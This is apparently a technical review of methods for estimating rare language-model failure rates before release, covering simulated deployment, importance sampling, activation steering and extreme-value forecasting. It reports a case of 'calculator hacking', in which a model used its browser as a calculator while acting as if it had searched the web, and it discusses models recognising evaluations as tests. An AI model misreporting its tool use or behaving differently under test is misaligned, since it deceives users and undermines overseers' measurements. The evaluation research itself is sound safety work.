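Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI samples on a large scale by cutting real ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message and having an unreleased model write the next reply. After the release of GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none. The 3/N rule would give an upper limit of about 4 per million, but they claimed a weaker limit of 29 per million because they assumed the search would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

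Realistic prompts also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. An automated detector labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

Even so, one forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which more samples would not fix. They add that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

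### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure's rate from far fewer samples. A tester alters the model so that the failure becomes common, samples from the altered model and corrects for the alteration. If p is the original distribution and q the altered one, the estimate from N responses drawn from q is

(1/N) · Σᵢ [ p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ) ] · f(yᵢ),

where f(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the response's weight. The tester computes it by running both models over the response and multiplying the token probabilities. The estimate is correct on average if q gives some probability to every failure that p can produce.

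Suppose a failure has probability 10⁻⁶ in the original model and 0.1 in the altered one, and the alteration has made every way of failing more common by the same factor. Each failure then has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.1, or 10⁻⁵. A thousand samples from the altered model contain about 100 failures, so the estimate of the original model's failure rate is about 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000, or 10⁻⁶. Its standard error is about 9.5% of the true rate. Sampling the original model directly would take about 110 million responses to reach the same precision.

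The ideal altered model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original. Rejection sampling gives this distribution when the scorer accepts only failures. Every weight would equal the failure rate, so one sample would be enough to measure it. But constructing the model exactly would require already knowing that rate.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does. Suppose the original's failure rate of 10⁻⁶ combines two routes, A with probability 4 × 10⁻⁷ and B with probability 6 × 10⁻⁷. The alteration raises A to 0.1 but lowers B to 10⁻⁹. A run of 1,000 samples almost always contains about 100 cases of A and none of B, so the estimate is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, less than half the true rate. About one run in a million includes a case of B, which has a weight of 600 and raises the estimate to 0.6. The average over all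 possible runs is still correct, but this doesn't make a single run reliable. An ordinary run also gives no sign of the problem, because all the weights it contains are equal.

### Altering activations or weights

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* builds the altered model by activation steering, partly removing a direction in the network's activations associated with refusing requests. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, the researchers can mix some of the original model's probabilities into every step, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose these settings with an automatic search.

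The researchers tested five models with safety training on 313 harmful requests, comparing their steered estimates with estimates from 10,000 plain samples per request. The steered estimates matched the plain ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for failure rates near 10⁻⁴. With 500 plain samples, the chance of seeing even one such failure is 5%. But 10,000 plain samples contain on average only one failure at that rate, so the comparison can't confirm estimates much below 10⁻⁴. The researchers also left out requests for which the plain samples contained no failures.

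*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* measures much rarer events by changing the model's weights. RePULSe also trained a second model to fail, but it used that model's outputs for training, while this method uses them only for measurement. Each of 300 training steps draws 128 texts from the altered model and adjusts it to increase a substitute signal that tends to rise with the event. A KL penalty discourages the model from concentrating on a few ways of producing the event, and becomes stronger when the importance weights grow too uneven. The researchers then freeze the altered model and draw new samples for the estimate.

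They tested the method on 319 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were appearances of a particular token, such as "Sorceress" within 50 tokens of "Once upon a time". The true rates of these events could be measured because, at each step of an ordinary text, the model computes a probability for the target token whether or not it samples that token. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, and averaging over many texts, gives an accurate rate even for tokens that almost never appear.

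For events that occur at rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts from GPT-2, about 1,100 samples were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including the computation used to train the altered model, the average saving in computation was more than 800-fold at this rarity for all three text lengths tested.

The gains were much smaller when the event required three particular words, at most 35-fold if the words had to be in a fixed order and 11-fold if they could be in any order. For the most common fixed-order event, which had a rate of 0.26%, plain sampling was about 60 times as efficient as training an altered model.

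The substitute signal has to cover every important way of failing. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the paper suggests a signal based on the delete command, since every such failure includes that command. But if the agent could also destroy the data by overwriting files, that signal might steer the altered model away from overwriting, and the KL penalty can't bring back a way of failing that the signal misses.

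### Sampling only the original model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. It extends many partial responses at once, each with a share of the total probability. At intervals, it groups similar responses by the model's internal activations or by their scores so far. It then copies responses in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total share the same. For example, if a group of ten responses with a combined share of 0.01 grows to 100, each gets a share of 0.0001. The estimate is the combined share of the finished responses that fail, and it is correct on average however the method groups responses.

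They also measured what happens when an altered model is built to produce too narrow a range of failures. A small story-writing model produced text above a high toxicity threshold with probability 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. Activation steering and another method that changes the sampling distribution estimated this to within 8%. The researchers then lowered the threshold, which raised the true probability to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the samples. Both methods' estimates were about 60% too low, while those from three of the four versions of the new method were within about 2%. A tester could build a new altered model for the lower threshold, but would not know to do so for a kind of failure they had overlooked.

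On three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues' average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for activation steering. Single runs can still be unreliable. For a story prompt with a toxicity rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the spread between runs was larger than the rate. On that prompt, the best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling.

### Rare answers and rare prompts

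All these methods keep the prompt fixed and measure how often sampling from it produces a failure. A failure can instead be rare because few prompts cause it. If e(x) is the probability that prompt x produces the failure, the failure rate in use is the average of e(x) over the prompts people send. Sampling a million outputs from a prompt with a low e(x) reveals nothing about the few prompts where e(x) is high.

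*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows that both kinds of variation matter. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of the 313 requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. With 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The researchers then had another model rewrite the requests without changing their meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated rate of harmful answers was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 28% in the worst of 25 rewrites. The researchers took too few plain samples to check the lower figure.

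*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method for estimating how rare a behaviour is across prompts. It needs only a model's responses, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret. A fixed procedure turns random numbers into 40-token prompts, using the vocabulary of a separate small model. RARETRAP tries 1,000 prompts, keeps the 10% with the most severe responses, and varies those to find more prompts with responses at least that severe. It repeats this until enough responses pass the target severity.

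For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the target was a response of at least 6,000 tokens. RARETRAP kept the top tenth three times, and about 23% of the last set reached the target. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. This took 3,700 calls, in which plain sampling would have found about one case. GPT-5.4 at very high effort had an estimated 1.3% probability of reaching 20,000 tokens.

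These figures describe artificial prompts, and Claude's provider blocked 73% of them. Changing the small model that supplies the vocabulary changed some estimates for open models by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of failure rates in deployment. They tested only overlong and repetitive responses, which are easy to grade by severity. Those grades guide the search, so it would have no guidance toward a failure that either happens or doesn't.

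### Extrapolating to deployment scale

Even if a tester can estimate the risk of each test prompt, a large service will receive prompts that are riskier than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how bad the worst of them will be. They call e(x) the elicitation probability and write Q(n) for the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n

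ln n ≈ c − a · ψ, where ψ = ln(−ln Q(n)),

with a and c constants. They fit this line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it.

In practice, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by a fixed factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. If this continues, one prompt in 10,000 has a risk above 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has a risk above 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts could support this forecast even if it produced no harmful answers.

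Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes a single pass through the network. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider set of misuse tests, their method underestimated the worst risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Activation-steered estimates could extend the method to the risk of any harmful answer, rather than one fixed sentence.

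The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries. Extending the line from 90,000 queries to a billion would stretch it by a further factor of 11,000, with no check on whether it stays straight. The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. People trying to break a model violate that assumption by changing their prompts when they fail.

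### How far this is from real agents

Agents produce much longer outputs than these tests covered, and importance weights become less stable with length because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total over 50 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.7, so weights typically vary by a factor of about two. Over 10,000 tokens the standard deviation is 10, a factor of about 22,000, and a few samples would determine nearly all of the estimate.

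An agent's next step also depends on files, websites and other people. Williams and colleagues simulated these conditions for coding agents, using about 120,000 work sessions by OpenAI employees. A language model invented the tools' responses and could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A second model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but 11.6% of the time when the first model lacked those aids.

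The simulation makes direct sampling of agents more realistic, but it does not make rare failures more common. None of these studies combines realistic agents with a method for estimating rates as low as 10⁻⁹. The closest result for such rates concerns single tokens in short texts.

### What a developer can claim

Sampling can at most put an upper limit on a behaviour's rate, so a developer can't use it to show that the behaviour is gone. The limit applies only to a stated range of prompts and a stated decoding rule, and it requires a scorer with a known miss rate.

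Importance sampling gives a more reliable lower limit on a failure's rate than an upper one. The estimate is never negative, and such a quantity exceeds 20 times its average at most 5% of the time. If the tester fixes the altered model before drawing the final samples, the true rate is therefore at least a twentieth of the estimate, with 95% confidence, even if the altered model misses some routes to the failure. No similar rule gives an upper limit, because the missed routes could account for almost all of the risk. That limit requires plain samples from the original model or a separate argument that the altered model covers every route.

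| Evidence for one prompt | What it supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No failures in 1 million plain samples | Rate below 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The same, with a scorer that misses half of failures | Rate below 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Importance-sampling estimate of 10⁻⁶ | Rate above 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Importance-sampling estimate of zero | No limit in either direction |

A before-and-after comparison can mislead for the same reason. In the two-route example, suppose training eliminates route A and leaves route B unchanged. The estimate from the old altered model falls from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to almost zero, but the true rate falls only from 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁷. The developer should build a new altered model after training, preferably by a different method, and check it on failures that the training did not target.

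Even an accurate rate applies only to the weights the developer tested, so a developer who plans to release those weights also needs a relearning test.
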